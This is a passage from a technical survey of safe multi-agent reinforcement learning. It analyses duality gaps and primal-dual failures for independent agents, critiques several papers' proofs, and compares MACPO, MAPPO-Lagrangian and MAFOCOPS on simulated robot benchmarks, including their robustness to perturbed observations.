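| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.018 | 0.25 | 0.232 |
| 0.5 | 0.086 | 0.5 | 0.414 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.468 | 0.9 | 0.432 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For independent agents, the curve of reward against allowed cost is convex, meaning each extra unit of allowed cost adds more reward than the last. A straight line lowered onto the curve from above can therefore touch it only at its two ends.

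### What learning methods do in this game

Suppose a primal-dual method finds the best joint policy for each multiplier, then changes the multiplier by 0.1 times the cost's excess over the limit. Below $\lambda=1$, both agents choose 1, the cost is 0.5 over the limit, and the multiplier rises by 0.05. Above $\lambda=1$, both choose 0 and the multiplier falls by 0.05. The method ends up alternating between a policy that exceeds the limit and one that earns no reward. Reward and cost both average 0.5 over iterations, so smoothed curves would again hide the violations.

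Smaller steps keep the multiplier closer to 1, but the policy still jumps from one extreme to the other. This differs from the oscillation caused by a badly chosen step size, which shrinks with smaller steps.

A single controller that picked both actions could also swing between the two policies, because they and all their mixtures tie at $\lambda=1$. A zero duality gap guarantees that the dual value equals the best safe value, but the policy a method returns may still be unsafe. The single controller can fix this by playing the average of the policies, which independent agents cannot do.

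Methods that update one agent at a time, as MAPPO-Lagrangian does, have a different problem. If agent 2 chooses 1, the cost is 1 whatever agent 1 does, so agent 1 gains by choosing 1 at any multiplier. Once both agents choose 1, neither gains by switching alone, and the multiplier grows forever without changing their choices.

The best safe policy, $p=q=0.293$, is a balance point at $\lambda\approx 0.414$, where neither agent can gain by changing its own probability. But if both probabilities rise slightly, the agents' gradients push them up further. A short stability calculation, which is new here, shows that simultaneous gradient updates with small steps move away from this point whatever the ratio between the policy and multiplier learning rates. Adding a proportional term to the multiplier, as PID methods do, makes the point stable if the term exceeds about 1.41 times the current excess.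 So some penalty methods can still work when no suitable multiplier exists, although this result assumes exact gradients and a start near the right policy.

The gap affects MACPO less because it does not search for a single global multiplier. In this game, however, its turn-by-turn updates can stop anywhere on the cost limit, because an agent that already uses the allowance does not reduce its share. For example, at $p=0.444$ and $q=0.1$, the team is at its limit and earns only 0.044.

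### The proof of a positive gap

Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that constrained cooperative problems can have a positive duality gap. They express the agents' independence as an extra equation on the occupation measure. For two agents, the probability of a joint action in any state must equal the product of the agents' separate probabilities. This equation is quadratic, and they know of no polynomial-time algorithm for the resulting problem.

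The difficulty arises only when there are both several agents and a cost limit. With one agent, the extra equation disappears and the problem becomes a linear program. With several agents but no cost limit, some deterministic policy is always optimal, and every deterministic policy is a product policy.

Their example also has two agents who choose 0 or 1. The agents earn 1 at each step if they match, and the discount factor is 0.5, so they can earn at most 2. One safety score counts the steps where both choose 0, another counts the steps where both choose 1, and each discounted total must be at least 1/8. The best product policy that meets both requirements earns 1.25 and the dual value is 2, so the gap is 0.75. When Chen and colleagues ran a primal-dual method, it alternated between both agents choosing 0 and both choosing 1. Each policy breaks one requirement, so the method never produced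 a safe policy.

They also show that a gap exists only if no optimal joint policy is a product policy. For example, the gap is zero when each agent's transitions depend only on its own state and action, and reward and cost are both sums of separate terms for each agent. Only each agent's own behavior matters in that case, so correlation brings no benefit. The buildings that share a limit on grid electricity are close to this case, but cars at a junction are not, because a crash depends on what two cars do together.

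The size of the gap for robots is an open question. The tiny games above have no options between their two extremes, but the ant can probably trade speed against distance from the wall smoothly. If so, legs that act independently may already achieve most of what a shared coin would offer.

*Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) reports a related failure in games where agents have different rewards but one common function tracks what each gains by changing its policy. In these games, solving the dual problem may not return a safe Nash equilibrium.

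### A bound that fails, and a method without multipliers

Chen and colleagues also bound how badly a primal-dual method can violate the limits. They state that, after enough iterations, a weighted sum of the expected violations is at most about twice the gap.

According to another new calculation, this bound is false as printed. In the paper's own example, each policy misses one requirement by 1/8, and the weight is about 14.7 even with the largest safety margin that a product policy allows. The weighted violation therefore stays at about 1.83, which exceeds twice the gap, 1.5. The proof fails because it needs the same comparison multiplier for all iterations, but Chen and colleagues pick a new one at each iteration. Using a single multiplier gives a valid bound, but only on the violation of the average cost, where a cautious policy can offset a dangerous one. The proof that the gap can be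 positive does not depend on this bound.

Their alternative has no multipliers. At each iteration it checks the safety requirements in random order. If it finds one that the team misses by more than a set tolerance, all the agents update to improve that safety score. Otherwise they update to raise reward. In the example above, it converged close to the best product policy from suitable starting points.

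The alternative method also has an error, which depends on how far the team's joint advantage is from the sum of the agents' separate advantages. Chen and colleagues give a second example, in which the agents must choose the same action almost all the time and earn reward only when both choose 0. The primal-dual method finds the best policy in one iteration. The alternative method never reaches a safe policy if the two agents' starting probabilities of choosing 0 add up to exactly 1. A 50/50 start meets this condition, so the case is not contrived, but sampling noise would soon break the equality that keeps the agents stuck. The primal-dual failure in the first example does not depend on such a coincidence.

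### Claims that teams have no gap

Khan and Subramanian (2023) reach the opposite conclusion in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs*. They study teams in which agents have different information and each can base its actions on all its past observations and actions. Their Theorem 1 states that the duality gap is zero, and they stress that each agent randomizes without common randomness. *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents* (2023) contains almost the same theorem.

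The two-agent game contradicts this claim. If the agents play once and nothing they do afterward has any reward or cost, the game fits Khan and Subramanian's model. The gap is still 0.414, because the model's longer histories do not help when there is nothing to remember before the only choice that matters.

The mistake is probably in how the proof uses convexity. It relies on a minimax theorem that needs a convex set of policies and a Lagrangian that is convex on that set (convex rather than concave because the objective is a cost to minimize). Averaging two policies by flipping one coin for the whole team keeps the Lagrangian convex, but the average is no longer a product policy. Averaging each agent's probabilities separately does give a product policy, but the Lagrangian is not convex under that kind of averaging. For example, at $\lambda=1$ in the cost form, the Lagrangian is −0.5 when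 both agents choose 1 and also when both choose 0. Convexity would therefore require a value of −0.5 or less at the halfway point $p=q=0.5$, but the value there is 0.

In their coordination-graph paper, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues restrict the problem to product policies and cite the single-agent result of Paternain and colleagues to state that Slater's condition ensures strong duality (a zero gap). They also assume that agents' transitions are independent and that rewards and costs are sums over pairs of agents. The two-agent game, repeated at every step, meets all these conditions with a single pair but has a nonzero gap, so the conditions do not guarantee strong duality. They would if rewards and costs were sums over single agents.

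Their algorithm is affected less than their theory, because the agents exchange messages before acting and so can choose a joint action. But with a fixed multiplier below 1, both agents would always choose action 1, and with a fixed multiplier above 1, both would always choose action 0. Trying every value of $\lambda$ would not produce a policy with an expected cost of 0.5 unless the agents coordinated to break the tie at $\lambda=1$.

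Larger networks do not help either. Paternain and colleagues extend their result to neural networks that can closely approximate every policy. They measure the distance between two policies as the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities, which ranges from 0 to 2. For a team, the network would have to approximate every joint policy, including the shared coin. In this game, two independent agents cannot get within a distance of less than 0.83 from the coin, however large their networks are.

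### What the convergence results establish

Most convergence results for multi-agent primal-dual methods don't guarantee the best safe policy. Chen and colleagues point out that the analysis of Safe Dec-PG shows only convergence to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, and not that the final policy is safe or close to optimal. They add that the result for DeCOM covers only the part of its policy that adjusts for constraints, with the other part held fixed.

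In *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization*, Kahe and Kebriaei acknowledge that the duality gap may be positive but solve the dual problem anyway. Their method updates the critics fastest, the policies more slowly and the multipliers slowest, so each policy can nearly settle before the penalty changes. Besides the consensus on multipliers mentioned earlier, they prove that the policies settle near a local optimum for fixed multipliers, and that the multipliers then converge as well.

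The last step assumes that each set of multipliers leads to exactly one policy, which changes continuously with them. The two-agent game violates this assumption because "both choose 1" and "both choose 0" are each stable at every positive multiplier. Kahe and Kebriaei defend the assumption with the implicit function theorem, which can be used to track one local optimum as the multiplier changes slightly but does not rule out others.

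They also prove that the final policy is safe if every multiplier ends strictly inside its allowed range. In the two-agent game, a team stuck on choosing 1 would push its multiplier to the upper limit, so this result would not apply.

Their bound on the loss from solving the dual includes the duality gap plus the largest possible value of an optimal multiplier. In the two-agent game, these two terms alone add up to 3.2, although the reward never exceeds 1. In their Cournot experiment with five agents, the method kept the constraint violation near zero while reducing the team's cost. This suggests that the gap does little harm in that game, but no one could have predicted this from the bound.

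### Shared coins and schedules

Common randomness removes the gap. If all agents see the full state and the same random number at each step, they can produce any joint policy, so the team is mathematically a single agent and Paternain and colleagues' result applies. The agents can generate the same numbers without communicating while they run if they use the same random number generator, start it from the same seed and keep their clocks aligned. In the two-agent game, common randomness raises the reward from 0.086 to 0.5. But if each agent misreads the coin 5% of the time, the expected cost rises to about 0.55, so the coin would need to favor tails slightly.

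A shared coin does not make the best policy easy to learn. Whether it lands heads or tails, the agents can still get stuck both choosing 1, because neither can lower the cost by changing its choice alone.

Another option is to save the policies from training and draw one at random before each episode. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) analyzes such mixtures for a single agent and notes that primal-dual methods generally need averaging to converge. In a team, all agents must load policies from the same training iteration. Suppose half the saved policies in the two-agent game are "both choose 1" and half are "both choose 0". With one shared draw, the average reward is 0.5 and the average cost is 0.5. If each agent draws separately, the average reward falls to 0.25 and the average cost rises to 0.75, which exceeds the limit.

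Agents can also switch between policies on a fixed schedule, without randomness. In Chen and colleagues' example, both agents can choose 0 at every step except the fourth, when both choose 1. With a discount factor of 0.5, the fourth step counts for exactly 1/8, so the team meets both requirements and earns the full 2 instead of 1.25. If the agents repeat the two-agent game with a discount factor of 0.99 and a cost limit of 50, alternating between 0 and 1 earns 49.7 at a cost of 49.7, while the best fixed product policy earns 8.6.

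The actors need the time step as an input to follow such a schedule. When actions change the state, switching during an episode can also have side effects. For example, a robot may fall over while changing from a fast gait to a cautious one. Switching only between episodes avoids this. Das and colleagues (2025) propose a Lagrangian method for constrained Markov games that also produces nonstationary policies.

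The multiplier can serve as the schedule if it keeps updating after training, as it does for the buildings that average their multipliers with their neighbors'. In the two-agent game, agents with the same multiplier would both choose 1 while it is below 1 and both choose 0 while it is above 1. The alternation that makes a single final policy fail would then produce the right average. If the agents' copies of the multiplier differ, the agents choose different actions whenever one copy is above 1 and the other is below.

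Like any method that limits expected cost, these repairs do not limit the cost of individual episodes. If the team in the two-agent game flips one coin per episode, it incurs a cost of 1 in half of its episodes, but the best product policy does too and earns much less reward.

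## Results on Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo

The faulty lemma and the duality gap matter less if the trained teams are safe anyway. Most of the evidence comes from Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, a set of simulated robots that Gu and colleagues built to test MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian. MuJoCo is a physics simulator, and an earlier benchmark, Multi-Agent MuJoCo, had divided control of its robots among several agents. Gu and colleagues kept the robots, physics and rewards, and added obstacles with costs.

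### Walls, bombs and cost limits

The benchmark's three main robots are the ant (eight joints), the half-cheetah (six joints) and the ManyAgent Ant, which is several ant-like segments joined in a row. All three earn reward mainly for running forwards.

A label such as 2x4 means two agents control four joints each. On the ant, 2x4 gives one agent the front legs and the other the back legs, 2x4d gives each agent a diagonal pair of legs, and 4x2 gives every leg its own agent. The half-cheetah and the ManyAgent Ant both come in 2x3, 3x2 and 6x1 versions, but for the ManyAgent Ant the second number is the number of segments per agent, not joints.

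| Task | A time step has a cost of 1 if | Cost limit | Costly steps allowed per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | the torso is less than 1.8 m from a wall of a 10 m wide corridor, or the robot topples | 0.2 | 2 |
| HalfCheetah | the torso is less than 9 m from a moving bomb | 5 | 50 |
| ManyAgent Ant | as for the ant, but the corridor is 9 m wide | 1 | 10 |
| ManyAgent Ant, folded corridor | as for the ant, but the corridor is 12 m wide and bends at 30 degrees | 10 | 100 |

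The last column converts each limit into the share of steps at which a cost may occur, assuming costs come at an even rate. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost of 1 at every step adds up to about 100, so a limit of 5 allows a cost at 5% of steps. The ant's limit allows almost no costs, while the robot in the folded corridor may spend a tenth of its time too close to a wall. Gu and colleagues do not explain why the limits differ so much. They list the first three limits only for MACPO, so MAPPO-Lagrangian may have had different ones.

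In a straight corridor, safety and speed hardly conflict. The ant has a strip 6.4 metres wide where it incurs no cost, and running straight down the middle is both fast and safe. The folded corridor is harder because the robot has to turn. If the corridor bends by 30 degrees and a robot in the middle keeps going straight, it gets too close to the wall about 8.4 metres after the bend. (It is unclear whether the ant's own corridor bends. Gu and colleagues' appendix describes folding walls, but the project site of the later journal version mentions only two walls 10 metres apart.)

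The half-cheetah also runs in a corridor, but touching its walls has no cost. The robot can only move forwards and backwards, so it has to keep its distance from the bomb by changing speed or reversing.

### One body, one cost

Like the ant's legs, the agents on each of these robots share one torso and its cost, so the tasks provide little evidence about assigning blame between separate robots. In *Safe Entropic Agents under Team Constraints*, Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism of the field, arguing that existing methods enforce limits on individual agents but overlook team risks, such as collisions between agents.

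The benchmark includes a task with two coupled half-cheetahs, which is a little closer to separate robots. Gu and colleagues describe this task but publish no results for it.

The benchmark tests whether agents can keep a robot safe when none of them controls it alone. It is also useful for studying team size, because the same six joints can be divided among two, three or six agents without changing the robot's body, the reward or the obstacles.

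### The original experiments

Gu and colleagues compared their two methods with MAPPO, HAPPO and IPPO. In IPPO (independent PPO), each agent runs PPO separately with its own critic. None of these three baselines accounts for cost. The team trained each method with five random seeds on nine tasks, which were three versions of each of three robots.

The published results are curves without a table of final scores, so they show which method did better but give no precise differences. Gu and colleagues draw these conclusions from them:

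- MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian started with unsafe policies and brought their costs down to zero on every task.
- MAPPO, HAPPO and IPPO largely violated the limits.
- MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward than MACPO, and both often earned more than IPPO.
- HAPPO earned the most reward, and no method beat it on any task.

On the ant tasks, MAPPO-Lagrangian also earned higher rewards than MAPPO, even though MAPPO has no constraint to satisfy. One reason may be that MAPPO-Lagrangian updates its agents in sequence, as does HAPPO, which also beat MAPPO. Another may be that the ant's cost covers toppling as well as walls, which teaches the robot to stay upright, as it must to run.

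HAPPO is a better baseline than MAPPO for measuring how much safety reduces reward, because it differs from MAPPO-Lagrangian mainly in having no penalty. HAPPO's reward was always at least as high as MAPPO-Lagrangian's, so safety probably did reduce reward, but the curves do not show exactly how much.

The drop in costs is the most convincing result. It occurred on all nine tasks with both methods, while three baselines with mostly the same settings stayed unsafe. Such a consistent difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only five seeds.

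### "Safe at every iteration" and unsafe starts

In their abstract, Gu and colleagues claim to guarantee safety at every iteration, but their proof assumes that the team starts safe. The teams in the experiments started unsafe, so the experiments test whether an unsafe team can become safe rather than the guarantee.

That property is useful, and arguably more practical than the one described in the abstract, since a newly initialized network is rarely safe. To test the property in the abstract, an experiment would have to start from a safe policy, such as one that keeps the ant still in the middle of the corridor, and check that no later policy exceeds the limit.

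Such an experiment would also need to report every run separately, because an average over seeds can hide violations. If four of five ant teams have a cost of zero and the fifth has a cost of 0.9, the average is 0.18. This is below the limit of 0.2, even though the fifth team's cost is 4.5 times the limit.

The unsafe period would matter a great deal on physical robots. At 16 full episodes per iteration, a team that needs 50 iterations to get below its cost limit would first run 800 episodes with an unsafe policy. Gu and colleagues write that their teams learned to satisfy the constraints quickly, but they do not add up the costs incurred before then.

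### Is MAPPO-Lagrangian safe in the folded corridor?

Videos of the ManyAgent Ant in the folded corridor have conflicting safety labels. In Gu and colleagues' code repository, captions for the 2x3 version label HAPPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian unsafe and MACPO safe. On the project site for the journal version, *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Robot Control*, a caption labels MAPPO-Lagrangian safe on the same task.

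The captions alone are not enough to settle this. The videos may show different training runs or stages of training, or one caption may be wrong. It is also unclear what "unsafe" means for a single video, because a team could satisfy the average limit of 10 and still produce an episode in which the robot visibly gets too close.

The cost curves for this corridor in the original paper's appendix are better evidence. Gu and colleagues conclude from them that both of their methods learned to satisfy the limit of 10 and none of the baselines did. This supports the "safe" label on average cost. However, the other label suggests that at least one MAPPO-Lagrangian team had an episode that its developers considered unsafe, so the result for this corridor is less certain than the results for the straight ones.

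### Robot arms and hands

Gu and colleagues also built Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite, in which the agents control the joints of Franka robot arms. In the lifting and stacking tasks, the gripper incurs a cost of 1 whenever it is within 2 cm of the table. In the peg-in-hole task, two arms have to bring a peg and a hole together without the peg entering a marked danger zone.

The paper has results only for the peg-in-hole task, where both methods brought the cost close to zero. This is far below the limit of 30, which by the earlier conversion allows a cost at 30% of steps. As on the half-cheetah, the result does not show whether the methods can make good use of a generous limit.

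In one version of the task, two agents control seven joints each, which presumably means one arm each. This is the closest the original experiments come to two separate robots. However, the cost depends on the position of the peg relative to the hole, which both arms affect, so this task doesn't test whether a method can assign blame to the right agent either.

The journal version added a third benchmark, Safe Multi-Agent Isaac Gym, whose simulator runs on graphics processors. In its hand-over task, one robotic hand passes an object to another, and one finger of the first hand has to stay within a restricted range of motion. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, describe a similar task in which one hand throws a ball to the other. A joint in the forefinger can bend 20 degrees to either side, and each time step it spends beyond 10 degrees has a cost of 1. Another version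 restricts the range of three forefinger joints.

Attributing the cost is almost trivial for these hands, because the agent that moves the restricted finger causes nearly all of it. On the ant, every agent has the same cost. Neither benchmark covers the cases in between, where several robots contribute to a violation by different amounts.

### A rerun with speed limits

Ji and colleagues also used the SafePO library to run the most detailed repeat of the comparison between MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, and they published final scores. The repeat is not fully independent, because Yaodong Yang is a senior author of both papers, but it uses separate implementations and a different constraint.

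In their multi-agent tasks, the robot incurs a cost of 1 at every time step when it moves faster than a set speed, and there are no walls or bombs. The undiscounted total cost is limited to 25 per episode. In an episode of 1,000 steps, the robot may therefore exceed the set speed 2.5% of the time, which is stricter than the original cost limit for the half-cheetah but looser than the one for the ant.

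The table shows the average reward and cost at the end of training. Costs above 25 are in bold for the two safe methods.

| Robot and version | MAPPO-Lagrangian: reward | Cost | MACPO: reward | Cost | HAPPO: reward | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant, 2x4 | 2,423 | 0.0 | 2,169 | 3.4 | 5,369 | 978 |
| Ant, 4x2 | 2,171 | 0.0 | 2,172 | 0.2 | 4,614 | 859 |
| HalfCheetah, 2x3 | 1,751 | 0.3 | 2,470 | **32.1** | 5,606 | 943 |
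| HalfCheetah, 6x1 | 1,439 | 0.6 | 1,831 | 9.3 | 5,541 | 944 |
| Hopper (one leg), 3x1 | 1,002 | 0.0 | 461 | **25.8** | 2,208 | 551 |
| Humanoid, 9 and 8 joints | 527 | 21.0 | 512 | **32.5** | 2,718 | 430 |
| Swimmer, 2x1 | 28 | **59.7** | −4 | 20.8 | 52 | 267 |
| Walker (two legs), 2x3 | 1,619 | 0.3 | 714 | **30.2** | 4,183 | 842 |

The main result of the original study holds up. On every task, both methods had far lower costs than HAPPO, which again earned the most reward.

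In the rerun, MACPO ended above the limit on four of the eight tasks and MAPPO-Lagrangian on one, which does not support the idea that MACPO's hard constraints make it safer. Most of MACPO's violations are small, though, and one, at 25.8, is practically at the limit. The largest violation is MAPPO-Lagrangian's on the swimmer, at 2.4 times the limit. Each score comes from ten evaluations with several seeds, but Ji and colleagues give neither the exact number of seeds nor the spread between them for these tasks, so differences of a few points could be noise.

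MACPO steers close to the cost limit with no safety margin, so it should be expected to end slightly above the limit about half the time. Higher reward would make these small overshoots a reasonable trade, and MACPO did earn more on the 2x3 half-cheetah. On the hopper and the walker, however, it earned less than half as much reward as MAPPO-Lagrangian and still had higher costs. MACPO's one success on the swimmer also means little, since a reward of −4 indicates that the robot did not learn to swim.

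MAPPO-Lagrangian has the opposite problem of being too cautious. Its cost was below 1 on six tasks, although the limit allowed 25. The 6x1 half-cheetah shows what this can cost. MACPO was also within the limit there, with a cost of 9.3, and earned 27% more reward. (Ji and colleagues list 0.78 as the multiplier's learning rate and 0.00001 as its starting value, but costs this far below the limit would fit better if the two values were the other way round and the multiplier barely moved.)

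MAPPO-Lagrangian also gave up much more reward for safety in this rerun, earning between 19% and 54% of HAPPO's reward. On the two ant tasks it earned only 50% and 57% as much as MAPPO, which it had beaten in the original study. The difference in constraints is probably the main reason, since a robot can run fast without touching a wall but not while obeying a speed limit. The reward a safe method gives up therefore depends heavily on the task, and the original corridor tasks were probably a favorable case.

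Ji and colleagues present these results in two ways that make the safe methods look better than they were. The multi-agent table in their main text leaves out the swimmer, so MAPPO-Lagrangian appears to satisfy the limit on every task. They also write that all safe algorithms kept their average cost within the limit on the speed tasks, but their tables show that at least one exceeded it, both for single agents and for teams.

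### The effect of splitting one robot

The rerun also gives some idea of how much reward a team loses by dividing control of one body. On the ant's speed task, a single agent trained with PPO-Lagrangian earned 3,222 with a constraint cost of 5.4, while MAPPO-Lagrangian earned 2,423 with two agents and 2,171 with four. The comparison is rough because the network and batch sizes differed, and the speed limits may have too.

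Going from two agents to six on the half-cheetah lowered MAPPO-Lagrangian's reward by 18% and MACPO's by 26%. Among the unconstrained methods, HAPPO lost 1% and MAPPO lost nothing. If the speed limit was the same in both versions, a larger team has more trouble staying safe even when it can run about as well.

MACPO's cost was lower with six agents than with two (9.3 against 32.1), although one would also expect more violations in a larger team because its agents check the limit separately. The larger team did not hurt MACPO on the ant either, where its reward was the same with four agents as with two, while HAPPO's fell by 14%. Two robots with two versions each are too few to separate the effect of team size from noise.

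### Reruns on the original benchmarks

Zhao and colleagues, again including Yang, reran MACPO on Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo and Safe Multi-Agent Isaac Gym and report that their method, MAFOCOPS, did better. MACPO also did badly in the *SafeDiSTL* experiments described earlier, which used separate robots instead of one body divided among agents.

A rerun by researchers at the University of Notre Dame has no such link to the original study. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports results for both methods on an Isaac Gym task in which six agents control a robotic hand to turn an object. MAPPO-Lagrangian had an average reward of 619 and no cost, while MACPO had an average reward of 526 and an average cost of 66.1. MAPPO-Lagrangian was better on both measures, whatever the cost limit was, as it was on the hopper and the walker.

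### When observations are wrong

The Notre Dame study mainly tested what happens after training if some agents receive slightly wrong observations. The researchers left the policies unchanged and added small, bounded errors to the observations of one, two or three of the six agents. Some errors were random, and others were targeted, meaning the researchers calculated them to raise the team's cost.

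The table shows the results for the hand with errors in three agents' observations. The last row uses the targeted errors that raised costs the most.

| Observations | MACPO: reward | Cost | MAPPO-Lagrangian: reward | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 526 | 66.1 | 619 | 0.0 |
| Random errors | 497 | 128.8 | 597 | 0.0 |
| Targeted errors | 538 | 129.8 | 627 | 21.4 |

Targeted errors roughly doubled MACPO's cost and raised MAPPO-Lagrangian's from zero to 21.4. Errors in just one agent's observations raised the costs to 106.5 and 8.3, respectively. The reward did not fall in any of these cases, so an operator who monitored only the reward would not have noticed a problem.

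Random errors harmed MACPO almost as much as targeted ones. This result is more worrying for ordinary use, because real sensors are noisy even without interference. MAPPO-Lagrangian's cost stayed at zero under random errors. Its caution may have helped, since a policy that keeps well away from the forbidden range can make small mistakes without entering it. MACPO's costs varied widely between episodes, with standard deviations of about 30 to 45, so its exact figures are uncertain.

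The researchers repeated the test on the half-cheetah with six agents. Costs rose as more agents received wrong observations with all four safe methods they tried, including two newer ones, but the paper shows these results only as curves. A third task, in which cars cross a road junction, involved only one of the newer methods.

These results are consistent with the training results, because a limit on expected cost applies only to the conditions in which the team trained. With no check on the limit after training, nothing corrects the team when its observations are wrong. The targeted errors are also a worst case. Calculating them required full access to the team's policies and critics, which an outsider would rarely have.

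The study also suggests that safety constraints can make a team easier to attack, because agents that rely on each other to stay within limits become more predictable. Its main experiments do not test this, because all four methods in them have constraints and none is compared with an unconstrained method such as MAPPO or HAPPO. An unconstrained team might be just as sensitive to wrong observations, or its costs might already be so high that the errors would make little difference.

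## Later methods and how they compare

Most later methods keep some of MACPO or MAPPO-Lagrangian and replace one part. SafeDiSTL and the coordination-graph method, both from 2026, change how agents divide or share costs. Others change the step each agent takes, the information it uses, or the Lagrange multiplier.

### MAFOCOPS: find the best policy, then fit the network to it

MAFOCOPS, the method of Zhao and colleagues, gives each agent the same constrained problem as MACPO but solves it differently. MACPO searches for a change in the network's parameters, which takes approximations. MAFOCOPS first ignores the network and finds the best probability for every action in every state. The other agents' policies and the visited states are fixed at this point, so the problem is convex and has no duality gap. If the current policy is safe, the solution is

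$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{Z(s)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\bar A(s,a)-\lambda A_C(s,a)}{\eta}\Big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's old policy, $\bar A$ is its reward advantage given the earlier agents' new policies, $A_C$ is its cost advantage, and $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. As in MACPO, $\lambda$ is the multiplier on cost and $\eta$ the multiplier on KL divergence. (Zhao and colleagues write $\nu$ for the first and $\lambda$ for the second.)

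Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with equal probability. The first has a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 2, and the second has advantages of −1 and −2. With $\eta=2.2$, the value used on the MuJoCo tasks, the best probability of the first action is 71% if $\lambda=0$, 50% if $\lambda=0.5$ and 29% if $\lambda=1$.

A network can rarely reproduce $\pi^*$ exactly, so the second stage trains it to minimize its KL divergence from $\pi^*$. Apart from a constant, the loss in each state is

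$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi)-\frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\big[w\,(\bar A-\lambda A_C)\big],$$

where $w$ is the usual probability ratio. $Z(s)$ is part of the constant, so the agent never has to calculate it. The result looks a lot like MAPPO-Lagrangian. Both use the same combined advantage, but MAFOCOPS discourages large changes with a KL penalty instead of clipping. It also drops samples from states where the policy has already moved too far, and stops the update when the average divergence passes a threshold.

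### The term set to zero

In theory, the agent would choose $\lambda$ by gradient descent on the dual problem, which gives

$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\alpha\,(e+\Delta_C).$$

As before, $e$ is the excess of the current cost over the limit, and $\Delta_C$ is the predicted change in cost when the agent switches to $\pi^*$. Zhao and colleagues set $\Delta_C$ to zero, arguing that $\pi^*$ is close to the old policy, whose average cost advantage is zero. They also keep $\lambda$ between zero and a cap, and carry its value from each iteration to the next.

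The omitted term plays the same role as the look-ahead in Algorithm 3. Without it, the multiplier follows the ordinary primal-dual rule and has the lag described earlier, so it keeps rising even when the next update should already remove the violation.

The multiplier also changes slowly on the MuJoCo tasks, where its learning rate is 0.00005. An excess of 10 raises it by 0.0005 per iteration. If each batch has 16,000 time steps, as in Gu and colleagues' experiments, a run of 10 million steps has 625 iterations, and an excess of 10 throughout would raise the multiplier by only about 0.3.

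Zhao and colleagues also derive a bound on the worst violation, but their proof repeats the mistake in Lemma 4.3, so the bound fails in the junction example too.

### Results for MAFOCOPS

Zhao and colleagues trained the methods on 13 versions of the ant, half-cheetah and ManyAgent Ant tasks, with five seeds each. They set each cost limit to half the cost that unconstrained methods incurred after a million steps, so the limits ranged from 25 to 80. All three safe methods met the limits. MAFOCOPS earned the most reward overall, although on the half-cheetah it learned faster but ended with about the same reward as the other two. On the four tasks with published scores, MAFOCOPS earned 67% to 96% of HAPPO's reward while incurring 5% to 17% of HAPPO's cost.

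MAPPO-Lagrangian behaved much like unconstrained MAPPO on every robot except the half-cheetah. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its soft constraints, but a simpler explanation is its settings. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, point out that the official implementation sets the multiplier's learning rate to 0.0000001, so the multiplier's starting value largely determines the penalty. They also treat 0.78 as the starting value, which supports the earlier reading of Gu and colleagues' unexplained "Lagrangian coef".

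At that rate the multiplier barely changes. It would rise from 0.78 to about 0.79 over a 10-million-step run in which the robot incurred a cost at every step, the look-ahead term averaged zero, and the agent adjusted its multiplier 200 times per iteration. Zhao and colleagues started it at 0.38 for the ant, 0.46 for the half-cheetah and 0.52 or 0.59 for the ManyAgent Ant. So they were probably comparing MAFOCOPS with a fixed penalty chosen for each type of robot, and a higher penalty would have given a more cautious baseline.

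In the Isaac Gym experiments, two robotic hands either passed an object from one to the other or rotated two objects around each other. MAPPO-Lagrangian was slow to become safe on both tasks. On the second, its cost dropped suddenly, and it lost much of its reward at the same time. MAFOCOPS had a similar drop but recovered to an acceptable reward, while MACPO was steadier but finished with a lower reward.

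MAFOCOPS is faster than MACPO, especially with larger teams. On the ManyAgent Ant, it processed 9% more time steps per second with two agents (253 against 232) and 58% more with eight (115 against 73). Both methods slow down a lot as the team grows because they update agents one at a time. MAFOCOPS saved at most 13 MiB of memory.

### Larger teams

A standard policy network has a fixed number of inputs, so a team trained with three robots cannot simply add a fourth. *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* introduces SS-MARL, which solves this with a graph neural network. Robots, obstacles and goals are points in a graph, and lines connect each robot to whatever it can sense or communicate with. The network computes a message along each line, weights the messages by learned importance and adds them up. The sum has the same length regardless of how many neighbors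 a robot has. Two rounds of messages let a robot use information from its neighbors' neighbors.

The update is MACPO's constrained step, with the recovery step described earlier for several costs. The safety proof also repeats Lemma 4.3, including its mistake.

The main test is a navigation task where each agent must reach its own goal while avoiding collisions, with a cost limit of one collision per agent per episode. The table includes a version of MACPO with a recurrent network, and InforMARL, which has a graph network but only a fixed penalty for collisions. SS-MARL and this version of MACPO share one policy among all agents.

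| Agents | SS-MARL: all reach goals | Cost | MACPO: all reach goals | Cost | InforMARL: all reach goals | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 100% | 2.1 | 87% | 7.7 | 98% | 3.9 |
| 6 | 93% | 4.1 | 0% | 23.5 | 52% | 11.7 |
| 9 | 3% | 7.0 | 0% | 38.2 | 0% | 14.0 |

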